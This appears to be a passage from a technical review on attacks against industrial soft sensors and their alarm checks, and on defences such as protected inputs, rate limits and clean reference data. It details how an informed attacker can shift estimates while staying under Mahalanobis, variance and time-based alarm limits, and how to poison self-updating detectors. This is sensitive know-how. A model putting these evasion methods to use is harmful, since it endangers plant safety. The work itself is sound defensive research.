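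Finally, the calculations leave out any measurement that the attacker cannot influence. If the attacker cannot alter one of the monitored inputs, access is only partial and the formula with the conditional covariance applies. Laboratory results provide a separate test of the estimate. With the noise and model spread assumed earlier for the example column, the difference between an estimate and a laboratory result has a standard deviation of about 0.102 points, which gives a 99 percent limit of 0.263. A shift of 0.296 points would exceed that limit at about 63 percent of laboratory samples. The largest shift from control of x1 alone, 0.066 points, would exceed it at only about 3 percent, and routine bias updating could absorb the shift before anyone noticed.

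## Testing against attackers who know the checks

For a linear soft sensor with a limit on Mahalanobis distance, a short formula gives the largest shift in the estimate that an attacker can cause without exceeding the limit. Such formulas rarely exist for neural networks or combinations of checks, so testers have to search, as an attacker would, for readings that shift the estimate while keeping every score below its limit. No published search of this kind appears to cover a soft sensor protected by the warning scores described here. The closest work concerns image classifiers, Bayesian regression models and detectors on a simulated chemical plant.

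### Detectors on a simulated plant

Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) ran the test that comes closest to a real plant, in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They used the Tennessee Eastman simulation, in which safety limits apply to five sensors: the pressure, level and temperature of the reactor, and the levels of the separator and the stripper. A detector for each of these sensors predicted its reading from 36 other sensors and nine control signals, and raised an alarm when the reading differed from the prediction by more than a threshold. The predictor was a linear regression, a neural network or the average of the two, and the training data came from 20 simulated runs of 72 hours each.

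The attacker had full knowledge but could alter only a limited number of sensors. The test measured how far the attacker could lower a critical sensor's reading without triggering an alarm. A falsely low pressure reading is dangerous because the controller may respond by raising the real pressure. In one simulated sensor attack, the reactor pressure exceeded its safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals after two hours.

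Attackers could still make effective changes without being detected by each of the three types of detector. The stripper level was the easiest target and the reactor temperature the hardest. The neural networks predicted the readings more accurately than the linear models, but the neural and combined detectors were often more vulnerable than the linear ones, sometimes much more. An engineer who chose a detector by its accuracy on normal data could therefore choose the weaker one. The combined detector averages two predictions and ignores the difference between them, so its poor result doesn't show whether ensemble disagreement can reveal manipulation.

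Ghafouri and colleagues then developed a method for choosing better alarm limits. It lowers the limit on the sensor where an undetected attack does the most harm and raises it where such an attack does the least, keeping the total number of false alarms about the same. It then recalculates the attack and repeats the adjustment. They tested the method only on the linear detectors, where it significantly reduced the impact of the worst attack without adding false alarms. However, the original limits already produced an average of one false alarm an hour, far more than most operators would investigate.

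An engineer can reallocate limits between warning scores in the same way. In the example column, 99.5 percent limits on both T² and SPE allow a shift of up to 0.274 points if the attacker controls both thermometers and 0.063 if the attacker controls only x1. If the engineer instead gives T² a false-alarm rate of 0.9 percent and SPE a rate of 0.1 percent, the total stays at about 1 percent. The largest shift then falls to 0.255 points for an attacker who controls both thermometers but rises to 0.074 for one who controls only x1. The better allocation depends on which access the engineer considers more likely.

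Li and colleagues studied the same kind of attack on Gaussian-process bands, also with Tennessee Eastman data. Their attacker tries to move the reactor pressure reading as far as possible while keeping every reading inside its band. The attacker can alter only some sensors, each by no more than a set amount. The defender chooses each band's confidence level and where to place the sensors, weighing false alarms against the impact of attacks.

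### Wrong answers with low uncertainty

In the plant studies, the detector compares a reading with a prediction. Other researchers have attacked the uncertainty score itself, mostly in classifiers. Their results show that detection can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Feinman and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used Monte Carlo dropout variance to detect altered images and caught 96 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that also kept the variance low, and it got past the same check 98 percent of the time. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) recounts both results and adds that the successful attack needed notably large changes to the images.

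*The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on Gaussian-process classifiers of spam, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the researchers' 2017 tests, some attacks had left the uncertainty normal without aiming to, and in 2018 they made this a requirement. An attacker with full knowledge of the model looked for the smallest change to an input that made the model more than 95 percent confident in the wrong class, with uncertainty no higher than on the original input.

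The attack succeeded every time, although the confidence often ended just short of the target, at around 94.8 percent. Keeping the uncertainty down required only slightly larger changes. For the digits 3 and 8, the average change was 0.030, compared with 0.029 when the attacker ignored uncertainty. For spam, it was 0.008 instead of 0.006.

The altered inputs also misled Bayesian neural networks that had not been used to create them. These networks often had low uncertainty on inputs they misclassified. Errors caused by a standard attack on an ordinary network tended to come with high uncertainty, so testing with only that attack would have made the uncertainty score look more useful than it was.

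An attacker on a plant only needs to keep uncertainty within the alarm limit, so requiring it to be no higher than for the original readings is stricter than necessary. In the example column, true readings of (2, 2) have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4.21. An attacker who must not exceed that distance can lower the estimate by 0.4 points, while one who can go up to the alarm limit of 9.21 can lower it by 0.496 points.

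Later studies attacked uncertainty estimates separately from predictions. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that corrupts a classifier's uncertainty estimates without changing its predicted classes. The attack requires the correct class of each input. In a plant, the equivalent would be the true quality value, which an attacker seldom has at the time of the attack. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng et al., 2022) describes an attack that makes classifiers confident about inputs from outside their training domain.

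Ledda and colleagues tested several methods against an attack that lowers uncertainty whether or not the answer is right. The models classified small colour photographs, and the attacker knew each model and could change every pixel value by up to about 3 percent of its range. Ensembles of five networks were the least robust. Their variance fell to about one millionth, while that of networks trained with dropout started at a similar level and fell only to about one ten-thousandth. When the researchers mixed in altered photographs of unfamiliar objects, some methods began to reject the ordinary photographs first.

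They describe these results as preliminary and suggest that a larger ensemble might do better. The ranking is also a poor guide to which score to install, because a score can be hard to lower and still fail to detect manipulation. Dropout did well because its variance was hard to lower, but in the earlier linear illustration that variance was the same for (1, 1) and (1, −1), so it could not detect the broken correlation.

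An attack of this type could hide a real problem in a plant. If an upset takes the column to a state outside the soft sensor's training data, the check should raise an alarm. An attacker could suppress the alarm by altering the readings just enough to bring the check's score back below its limit, and would not need to produce any particular estimate. Ledda and colleagues also define the opposite attack, which raises uncertainty until people stop relying on the model, but left testing it to later work.

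### Bayesian regression under attack

A soft sensor predicts a number, so attacks on regression models are more relevant than attacks on classifiers. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) tested such attacks on Bayesian linear regression and on a small Bayesian neural network. The attacker either moves the predicted mean towards a chosen value or tries to give the whole predictive distribution a chosen mean and variance. The attacker usually knows the model completely and can change all the inputs, as long as the Euclidean length of the change stays within a limit ε.

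For a linear model with coefficients μ, the largest possible change in the predicted mean is

ε‖μ‖,

which the attacker reaches by changing each input in proportion to its coefficient. The next table shows the effect on three public data sets, where the attacker tried to move every prediction to twice the average response. It gives the root-mean-square error of the predictions against the true values.

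| Data set | Inputs | No attack | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White wine quality | 11 | 0.90 | 2.04 | 4.75 |
| Heating load of buildings | 8 | 0.80 | 1.38 | 2.90 |
| California house prices | 8 | 0.80 | 2.31 | 2.37 |

The wine scores run only from 3 to 8, so an error of 4.75 covers almost the whole scale. The error on house prices hardly rises once ε exceeds 0.2, because the attacker has nearly reached the target by then. The attacker had no alarm to avoid in these tests, so the results show what the size limit alone allows. A change of 0.2 can be small or large depending on how the inputs are scaled.

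In a test on artificial data with true coefficients of −1 and 2, Arce and colleagues report that a change of about 0.2 raised the predicted mean from −0.5 to 1.9. This result needs caution because, under their own formula, a change of that size can raise the mean by at most about 0.45.

The results on uncertainty depend strongly on the training data. With 1,000 artificial samples and two uncorrelated inputs, nearly all the predictive variance was noise, which an attacker cannot influence through the inputs. An attack meant to quadruple the variance therefore had little epistemic uncertainty to increase. Arce and colleagues cut the data to ten samples to make epistemic uncertainty a larger share of the variance. Even then, for a point surrounded by training data, an input change of size 1 could not produce the variance the attacker wanted.

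With 1,000 samples and a correlation of about 0.99 between the two inputs, the attacker could raise the variance by breaking the relation between them. An attack of the same size, also with 1,000 samples, had failed to raise it when the inputs were uncorrelated. Arce and colleagues mention reducing such correlation as a partial defence. This would make the uncertainty harder to inflate, but removing a redundant thermometer would also remove a reading that can reveal manipulation of the others.

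In all these tests, the attacker either wanted the variance to rise or ignored it. An attacker facing a variance alarm wants to move the mean while keeping the variance low, and the regression experiments did not test this. Such an attack can be easy against a linear model. In the artificial data with uncorrelated inputs, the epistemic variance depends only on the distance of the inputs from zero. If the true inputs are (1, 0), the predicted mean is about −1. An attacker could change them to roughly (−0.45, 0.89), which is the same distance from zero, and raise the mean to about 2.24 without changing the variance. No 2026 study appears to have tested this attack on a nonlinear regression model.

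The setting of the neural network experiment resembles a manipulated soft sensor. A winery reports 11 laboratory measurements to an agency, which predicts the wine's quality and calculates its value. The true measurements of one wine give a value of about 1.4. A change of size 0.5 to the measurements raised this to the winery's target of 3. A separate attack of size 0.7 raised both the mean and the variance, and increased the predicted probability that the quality exceeded 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9.

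Arce and colleagues repeated the attack on the wine's value with an attacker who knew less. The table shows the typical distance from the target of 3 at size 0.5, and the share of the original 1.6 gap that the attacker closed. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that every attack started from 1.4.

| What the attacker lacked | Distance from target | Share of gap closed |
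|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the training data | 0.73 | 54% |
| The four least predictive inputs | 0.43 | 73% |
| The four most predictive inputs | 1.36 | 15% |

Keeping the network's structure secret gave little protection, because an attacker who had only the training data did almost as well as one with full knowledge. Denying the attacker the most predictive inputs made the largest difference, which supports securing those instruments first.

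### The argument that ideal Bayesian models resist attack

Some researchers have argued that good enough uncertainty estimates would defeat these attacks altogether. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove a version of this claim for classifiers. They define an adversarial example as either an input far from the training data that the model classifies with confidence, or a small change to an input that makes the model switch from one confident answer to another.

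The proof starts from a Bayesian network that classifies every training point correctly and with certainty. Because the network's output is continuous, it gives the same confident answer within a small ball around each training point. The proof then assumes that epistemic uncertainty is high everywhere outside these balls. Under this assumption, the network makes no confident errors, because any input inside a ball gets the same class as the training point at its centre, and the network is uncertain about all other inputs, so the user can reject its answers there.

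A model could satisfy this trivially by rejecting everything it had not seen before. To prevent this, Gal and Smith require the model to be invariant to any transformation that the data are invariant to. In their example, two classes lie on two concentric spheres, and a model that is invariant to rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every other point on them.

They also tested the idea on artificial images of three digits. They sampled the weights of a Bayesian network by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that many researchers regard as the most accurate. The table compares the Bayesian network with an ordinary one under an attack designed to change the predicted class.

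| Network | Largest change per pixel | Changed by the attack | Changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.1 | 14% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% |
| Bayesian | 0.2 | 32% | 23% |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% |

The attack on the Bayesian network did little better than noise of the same size, and the network became less certain as the attack proceeded. The ordinary network was almost completely confident in its wrong answers at the larger attack size. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018) similarly found that adversarial examples in the two-sphere problem tended to have high uncertainty under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) reported that a Bayesian network was much more robust than an ordinary one, but they computed the attacks on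 an ordinary network, so the attacker did not know the model under attack.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, reach the opposite conclusion. They attacked both the predictions of Bayesian networks and the use of uncertainty to detect altered images. Even fairly simple attacks succeeded, including against networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier studies that had claimed robustness. The theorem still holds for models that meet its conditions, but these results are strong evidence against assuming that a real network meets them, even with the best sampling method.

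Gal and Smith acknowledge this limit, writing that their proof is "not an 'existence' proof" and that some Gaussian processes would fail because their uncertainty rises too slowly or not at all. In their own experiments, dropout failed because it left "holes" of low uncertainty far from the training data.

The two-point Gaussian process shows how much the check's protection depends on the speed of that rise. Suppose the true input is 0, the attacker can change it by at most 1, and the alarm limit on the variance is 0.1. Without the check, the attacker can shift the estimate by up to 0.53. With a length scale of 1, the check reduces this to 0.12, because only inputs close to 0 pass. This is the protection described by the theorem, here in a regression model. With a length scale of 3, the variance stays below the limit over the whole range, and the attacker can still shift the estimate by 0.50.

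The other conditions are also hard to meet in a plant. Laboratory results contain noise, so a soft sensor should not reproduce its training values exactly, although Gal and Smith suggest that the proof could allow for noise. The greater difficulty is that a plant has no known counterpart of rotation that would let a few hundred samples represent all its normal states. Gal and Smith also point out that a nearest-neighbour check with a tight limit is safe in their sense but rejects many valid inputs. For a soft sensor, those rejections would be false alarms.

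Even a perfect model would not protect against every manipulation, because under the theorem the right answer depends on the input the model receives. If someone alters a picture of a 3 until it really is a picture of an 8, then 8 is the right answer. If someone replaces the column's readings with genuine readings from another day, the estimate is right for that day but wrong for the current one, because the impurity in the column has not changed. The change from 0 to 2 in the two-point example is a manipulation of this kind. With a length scale of 1, it shifts the estimate by 0.99 without raising the variance.

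Another theoretical argument is that, with unlimited data, the slopes of the many plausible networks average to zero, so an attacker who follows the average slope learns nothing. This cannot protect a soft sensor in the directions that matter most, which are those in which the readings move when quality changes. The estimate has to respond to these movements, so its average slope in those directions cannot be zero.

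### From images to a few correlated readings

A soft sensor is harder to attack than an image classifier, partly because an attacker has fewer inputs to change. An attack on an image can combine thousands of tiny effects, far more than a soft sensor with two inputs, or even 23, allows. A small photograph in the tests by Ledda and colleagues contains 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 3 percent of its range produces a total change with a Euclidean length of about 1.7. The same change to two thermometer readings has a length of 0.04.

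Attackers also usually have narrower access to a plant than to an image. They can normally alter all of an image, but in a plant they may reach only one controller or one group of instruments. The unaltered readings then limit how large a shift can go undetected, as in the example column. Image studies have no equivalent of this protection.

Other differences favour the attacker. Image studies keep the changes small so that a person would not notice them. A person cannot tell by looking at a set of temperatures that they belong to another day, so an attacker can make large changes as long as the readings agree with each other. Ledda and colleagues also observed that attacks on the predicted class first raised the uncertainty, as the image approached the boundary between classes, and lowered it only afterwards. An attacker does not need to push a soft sensor across such a boundary. If a plant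 has operated at every impurity from 1.8 to 2.2 percent, its training data cover that whole range, and an attacker can move the estimate gradually without crossing a region of high uncertainty.

For these reasons, success rates and method rankings from image studies are a poor basis for predicting how a soft sensor will perform. Those studies also show, more generally, that a score that detects ordinary attacks can fail completely once the attacker takes it into account. That finding does carry over, because it does not depend on large image networks. Grosse and colleagues found the same with Gaussian processes, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that their plant detectors remained vulnerable.

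### What an informed-attacker test must report

Ghafouri and colleagues define their attacker by capability, knowledge and objective. A test report needs all three, plus the checks that were running and the result. The table shows how this would look for the example column.

| Item | Entry for the example column |
|---|---|
| Objective | Lower the estimated impurity as far as possible |
| Capability | Case A: change x1 and x2 at the same time, by any amount. Case B: change x1 only |
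| Knowledge | Soft sensor, covariance matrix, alarm limit and current readings |
| Checks | Squared Mahalanobis distance, limit 9.21, false-alarm rate 1 percent |
| Largest undetected shift from (0, 0) | A: 0.296 points. B: 0.066 points |
| Largest undetected shift from (2, 2) | A: 0.496 points. B: 0.060 points |
| Quality of the search | Exact, from a formula |

The result should be how far an attacker can shift the soft sensor's prediction without raising an alarm, in the units of the quality variable. A detection rate is of little use here, because a successful search finds readings that raise no alarm. The shift varies with the true state of the plant, so testers should report its typical and largest values over many clean records.

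All the installed checks should run together during the test, with the limits the plant will use and with any automatic updating switched on. A check could appear to resist attack only because its limit is too low for daily use, so the report should also give the false-alarm rate on the third block of clean records.

A poor search for attacks makes any check look strong, so the search should be tested as carefully as the check. The engineer can first run it on a linear soft sensor, where it should find the shift that the formula gives. On the installed model, it should find a shift at least as large as replaying clean records would cause. Giving the attacker more freedom should never make the attacker's best result worse. When Arce and colleagues raised the limit on the size of changes to the house-price data from 0.2 to 0.5, the average distance from the attacker's target distribution rose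 slightly, from 0.82 to 0.89. The difference is within the margin of error, but every change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.5, so a perfect search could not have done worse. If a method can prove an upper bound on the shift, the report should give that too.

When a score involves chance, the engineer should recalculate it many times for each attack and report how often the attack passes. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, gives a slightly different variance each time, so readings that pass once may raise an alarm on the next calculation. A manipulation that has to last for hours must pass at every reading, so a small chance of an alarm each minute can become a large chance over the whole attack.

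The largest shift in the estimate may not cause the most damage. A slow controller might not respond to a large shift lasting five minutes but respond fully to a smaller one lasting all day. The Tennessee Eastman simulation includes the controllers, so Ghafouri and colleagues could trace how a false reading affected the real pressure in the reactor. For a plant like Oita, the equivalent result would be the product's real impurity after the controller acted on the false estimate.

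## Reducing the shift that can go undetected

An attacker who controls both thermometers in the example column can move the estimate by 0.296 points without raising an alarm. Lowering the alarm limit reduces this shift slowly and adds many false alarms. An engineer can usually gain more by adding something to the checks that the attacker cannot alter, such as a protected reading, a physical limit or a fixed set of reference data.

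### Protecting and choosing inputs

A protected input is a reading that the engineer has good reason to believe an attacker cannot change, for example because it has its own cable and input module. The formula for partial access contains the term b_Aᵀ V b_A, which is the variance left in the estimate once the protected readings are known. The smaller this variance, the less an attacker can shift the estimate without being detected, so the reading most worth protecting is the one whose protection reduces the variance most.

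The table applies the formula to the example column with its third thermometer, x3, at average conditions. The Mahalanobis check uses all three readings and has a 99 percent limit of 11.34.

| Protected readings | Remaining variance of the estimate | Largest undetected shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0095 | 0.328 points |
| x3 | 0.0014 | 0.126 points |
| x2 | 0.00048 | 0.073 points |
| x2 and x3 | 0.00037 | 0.065 points |

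Protecting x2 helps more than protecting x3 because the soft sensor uses x2 directly. Protecting x3 as well adds little. Monitoring the third thermometer without protecting any input lets a slightly larger shift go undetected than monitoring only two, because the extra input raises the limit.

The engineer could also build the soft sensor from protected readings alone. Changes in x1 and x2 would not affect the x3-only model described earlier, but it is less accurate.

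With many candidate instruments, the choice becomes a problem in its own right. Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, in *Resilient Observation Selection in Adversarial Settings*, a 2015 conference paper, studied it for Gaussian processes. A designer picks N sensors, an attacker then disables the K whose loss does the most harm, and the designer wants the prediction to have the smallest possible variance afterwards. If Y is the predicted quantity, S the chosen set and A the disabled part of it, the problem is

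min over S of max over A of Var(Y | S without A).

This variance depends on the covariances and not on the readings, so the designer can solve the problem before installing any sensors. An exact solution is impractical for large cases, so the proposed method is greedy. It first takes the K + 1 sensors that are most informative individually, since the attacker can disable all but one of them. It then adds sensors one at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves the lowest variance after the worst attack.

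They tested the method on 37 traffic stations around San Francisco Bay, choosing seven to predict the average traffic flow. With one or two stations disabled, a selection that ignored attacks had a variance 17 to 49 percent higher than the resilient selection's. With five disabled, its variance was about eight times as high. Without an attack, its variance was less than 9 percent lower than the resilient selection's when the designer had planned for one or two losses, and less than 32 percent lower when the designer had planned for more.

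Laszka and colleagues modelled missing readings, which an operator notices, but their calculation also covers false readings for a linear soft sensor with a Mahalanobis limit. If Y is the soft sensor's estimate and S includes all its inputs, the variance they minimise is the one in the table above. For a fixed number of monitored readings, a selection that keeps this variance small therefore also keeps the largest undetected shift small.

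Protecting the signal path costs money for separate wiring and equipment, and it does not help if someone interferes with the instrument itself.

### Testing the estimate against a physical limit over time

A physical limit on how fast a quantity can change restricts the attacker even when every input is false, because the limit applies to the estimate. *ConfGuard* uses such a limit for aircraft engines. A neural network reads 30 flight cycles of simulated turbofan data and predicts how many cycles the engine has left, up to a cap of 125. This network predicts equipment life and is not a process soft sensor, but both face similar manipulation.

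The check relies on the fact that an engine loses at most one cycle of remaining life per cycle and never regains any. It subtracts the elapsed cycles from each recent accepted prediction and takes the median of the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network predicted 80 cycles of life 30 cycles ago, 71 cycles 20 cycles ago and 59 cycles 10 cycles ago. Subtracting the elapsed cycles gives 50, 51 and 49, so the median is 50. With a tolerance of 20, the check accepts a new prediction between 30 and 70 and raises an alarm outside that range. The upper limit is looser near the cap of 125 cycles, because a healthy engine can stay at the cap for some time. The check also raises an alarm if the lower end of the prediction interval falls too far below zero.

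The main test covered 10,196 windows of data from 100 engines. The attacker knew the check and tried to make a healthy engine, one with more than 60 cycles left, appear to need immediate maintenance. With only a fixed range from 0 to 125 as the check, the attacker could do this without raising an alarm in 52.9 percent of healthy windows. With the time-based check and a history of 30 predictions, this fell to 4.6 percent. The share of critical windows in which the attacker could hide a failing engine fell from 15.1 percent to zero.

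The same tests included a Mahalanobis limit on the readings and a limit on the width of an interval that depended on the spread of an ensemble. The table gives the share of healthy windows in which each attack succeeded without an alarm. The fixed attack applied the same precomputed change to every engine.

| Check | Alarms on clean data | Fixed attack | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval width | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
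| Mahalanobis distance | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Time-based check | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

An engineer who had tested only the fixed attack would have chosen Mahalanobis distance, but its median undetected shift against the informed attacker was 54.1 cycles. These results are the closest published evidence on how the two warning scores perform against an informed attacker in an industrial regression task, although the engines were simulated.

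The 4.6 percent applies only to a single false window after a history free of manipulation. A persistent attacker can move the prediction down a little at a time. Each accepted prediction joins the history, so the false values gradually lower the median. Such an attacker succeeded in 63.8 percent of healthy windows, and needed about four windows to take an engine's prediction from the cap to a level that triggers a false maintenance order.

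### Calibrating a check that depends on its own history

The time-based check also shows how calibration can go wrong. With a history of five predictions, limits set window by window to give 5 percent false alarms gave 14 percent on new engines. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from independent. The check also leaves rejected predictions out of the history. If the prediction has genuinely changed, the check compares the next one with outdated values, so one false alarm can start a run of them.

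*ConfGuard* therefore calibrates on whole equipment histories. The engineer runs the complete check on each of m clean histories with the limits multiplied by a factor λ, and records the share of windows that raise an alarm. Let L_i(λ) be the largest such share for history i at λ or any higher factor. The chosen factor is the smallest one for which

(L_1(λ) + … + L_m(λ) + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ ρ,

where ρ is the intended false-alarm rate. For 5 percent, this takes at least 19 histories. It reduced the false-alarm rate from 14 to 3.4 percent. The guarantee holds on average over engines that resemble the calibration set, so a particular engine can still have many more false alarms.

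For a continuous plant, a production campaign between two shutdowns might correspond to an engine's history. A plant with one campaign a year would need about two decades to collect 19 campaigns. Shorter periods, such as weeks, are more practical if the engineer restarts the check's history at the start of each period.

### Which process quantities have such limits

Few quality variables are limited as strictly as engine life. The closest are quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the conversion of an irreversible reaction in a closed batch or the activity of a catalyst between regenerations. Comparing estimates with an earlier, trustworthy value can reveal a false estimate that moves in the opposite direction, however slowly.

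Many other quantities have a limit on speed. The level in a tank cannot change faster than its flows allow, and a large mass of liquid warms no faster than its heat supply permits. In a well-mixed vessel, the concentration C follows

dC/dt = (C_in − C)/T,

where C_in is the concentration of the incoming liquid and T is the volume divided by the flow. Suppose the impurity in such a vessel is 2.0 percent, the incoming liquid never exceeds 2.3 percent, and T is 60 minutes. The true impurity can then rise by at most 0.005 points a minute. A false jump of 0.296 points would break this limit at once. An attacker who imitates the fastest natural rise would still reach 0.19 points after an hour and 0.26 after two.

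A limit on how fast a reading can change delays the attacker and gives the laboratory time to respond, but it doesn't stop a slow shift. The limit also depends on an accurate flow reading, since a falsely high flow would make faster changes seem possible. Some quantities have no useful limit. Feed composition, for example, can change almost instantly when operators switch tanks.

The engineer has to set the length of the history in units of time. On a Porto metro compressor with readings every ten minutes, *ConfGuard* allowed the attack in 10.4 percent of healthy windows with a history of ten readings and in 20.2 percent with a history of 30. On the simulated engines, the longer history worked better against a persistent attacker.

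### Keeping the reference data clean

The persistent attacker succeeds because the check learns from the values it accepts. An applicability domain that updates itself has the same weakness. Suppose the software for the example column recalculates the mean every week from readings that raised no alarm and leaves the covariance unchanged. An attacker who controls both thermometers can hold the estimate 0.296 points from its mean for a week. The average of the false readings then becomes the new mean, and the attacker can move the estimate another 0.296 points. After four weeks, the shift could reach almost 1.2 points without an alarm.

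Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, showed this effect in a neural-network detector. They used data from a water-treatment testbed in Singapore and simulated seven attacks on tank-level readings. The attacker knew the detector, controlled one sensor and sent only false readings that raised no alarm. The detector periodically retrained on the readings it had accepted, until it also accepted a level it would previously have flagged.

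All seven attacks using the simpler of two methods succeeded against a detector that examined two readings at a time, and six succeeded when it examined 30. Longer sequences generally meant the attacker had to contaminate more data, while the detector's overall score for finding attacks fell only slightly. Lowering the alarm limit also made some attacks fail. In tests on artificial signals, the attacker often had to supply false data several times the size of the original training set, which would take a long time in a plant.

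Leaving the reference unchanged would prevent contamination but cause more false alarms as the plant ages. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work on the same testbed, where a detector trained on old data became useless after the process drifted. *ConfGuard* found a similar trade-off in 2026. Updating the history only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced the persistent attacker's success rate from 63.8 to 48.0 percent. When inspections were 50 cycles apart, the success rate rose to 65.5 percent because the reference had become too old to follow the engine closely.

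For a soft sensor, laboratory results can replace inspections. The engineer keeps the last reviewed model and domain, and approves an update only if recent laboratory results agree with that model's estimates. A single comparison is weak evidence. In the example column, a shift of 0.1 points would stay within the 99 percent limit on a single laboratory difference about 94 percent of the time. The average of 30 differences has a standard deviation of only about 0.019 points if their errors are independent, so a steady shift of 0.1 points would be easy to detect.

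This comparison must use estimates made before any bias updating, because updating would hide the shift. It cannot distinguish manipulation from ageing, so someone still has to find the cause. The engineer should also limit the total distance the domain's mean may move from its last reviewed value, since a limit on each update alone would still let small steps accumulate.

### What proven bounds guarantee

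A proven bound can show how much shift remains possible under stated assumptions, though it doesn't detect manipulation. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) ask how many inputs an attacker must change to turn a confident answer into a confident wrong one. Their guarantee covers every possible combination of input values in the domain.

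The method divides the input space into slices. For each training sample, it finds the largest possible increase in the sample's term in the Gaussian-process mean as one input moves through the slices. Adding these increases across samples gives an upper bound on the change that this input can cause. Adding the bounds for the n most influential inputs gives an upper bound on the effect of changing any n inputs.

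In one test, with 50 artificial samples and eight inputs, the method proved that changing a single input could move the underlying function by at most 0.220. A confident error required a shift of 0.321, so the attacker had to change at least two inputs. A direct search found a single-input change that moved the function by 0.144, so the true maximum is between 0.144 and 0.220. On a spam data set with 57 inputs, the bound did not rule out a confident error from changing one input.

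The bounds become looser as the number of training samples grows. Sparse approximations help, but they can reduce accuracy. In a test on handwritten digits with a model that had two inducing inputs, the guarantee was that an attacker would have to change three pixels, but the model was only 78 percent accurate. With five, accuracy rose above 90 percent and the guarantee fell to two pixels.

*Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples* (Maeshima and Otsuka, 2024) gives a bound on the probability that a two-class classifier mislabels an altered input. The bound depends on the size of the change, the kernel and the closest pair of training samples with different labels. It assumes that these two samples largely determine the mean near them.

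They tested it on photographs from ten classes, comparing two classes at a time and ignoring the influence of all the other samples. The bound held for 99.0 to 99.99 percent of the images, depending on the kernel settings. The exceptions were much closer to the other class, typically at distances of 19 to 51, compared with 90 for all images. The bound was therefore least reliable for the images an attacker could alter most easily.

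### Why classification bounds do not carry over directly

A classifier's answer stays the same until the input crosses a boundary, so a proof only has to show that the attacker cannot reach it. For example, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) calculates the lowest and highest class probability within a region around an input. A soft sensor has no such boundary, and even a small change in its estimate may matter to a controller.

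The engineer could split the data into two classes, such as impurity above and below 2.1 percent. But the training data might contain nearly identical readings with impurities of 2.09 and 2.11 percent. The bound by Maeshima and Otsuka applies only while the altered input stays closer to its original sample than to the sample with the other label, so it would cover almost no change to these readings.

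Smith and colleagues left the variance out of their bound, partly because the mean usually returns to about zero where the model is uncertain. Zero means undecided for their classifier, but for a soft sensor with centred outputs it means average quality, which looks normal to an operator.

Their inner calculation does apply to regression, because it bounds the change in the mean before any conversion to classes. In the two-point Gaussian process with a length scale of 1, the estimate always lies between about −0.08 and 0.99, so no change to the input can shift it by more than about 1.07. This bound is valid, but it is slightly larger than the whole range of the training outputs.

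A more useful bound for a soft sensor assumes a limit on how much the readings can change, as in the method of Patanè and colleagues described earlier. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) consider the probability that the prediction stays within a chosen distance δ of its original value throughout a region of inputs. An engineer could set δ to the largest shift the controller can tolerate. This probability describes uncertainty about the fitted function, so it is not the probability that an attack will fail.

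### When a second score helps

If either of two scores can raise an alarm, a manipulated input must pass both checks to go undetected. Adding the second score reduces the largest undetected shift only if it flags the inputs that pass the first check and shift the estimate most. A fair comparison between using one score and using both keeps the total false-alarm rate the same.

The table shows the Mahalanobis check on x1 and x2 alone and paired with various other scores. Used alone, the check has a 99 percent limit, and each check in a pair has a 99.5 percent limit, so the total false-alarm rate is at most 1 percent. The true readings are at their averages.

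| Second score | Attacker controls x1 and x2 | Attacker controls x1 only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.296 points | 0.066 points |
| Range of an unrelated pressure reading | 0.317 points | 0.071 points |
| Range of the estimate | 0.274 points | 0.071 points |
| Comparison with a model that uses protected x3 | 0.105 points | 0.071 points |

The pressure check increases the largest undetected shift because it uses half of the false-alarm allowance without restricting the estimate. Limiting the estimate reduces the shift slightly when the attacker has full access, but increases it slightly when the attacker controls one thermometer. The protected third thermometer cuts the largest shift by almost two-thirds. Giving the two scores unequal shares of the allowance, as described earlier, can reduce these shifts a little.

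A limit on the estimate becomes more valuable as inputs are added. With 23 inputs and only the Mahalanobis check, an attacker with full access can move the estimate by up to 6.4 standard deviations undetected. Adding a limit on the estimate reduces this to 2.8. The Mahalanobis limit is higher when both checks are used, but this increases the largest undetected shift from one controlled reading by only about 3 percent.

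If two scores rank inputs in nearly the same order, as Mahalanobis distance and the disagreement of bootstrapped linear models do, using both detects few shifts that one alone would miss. The second score adds few false alarms, but it gives the plant another model to maintain.

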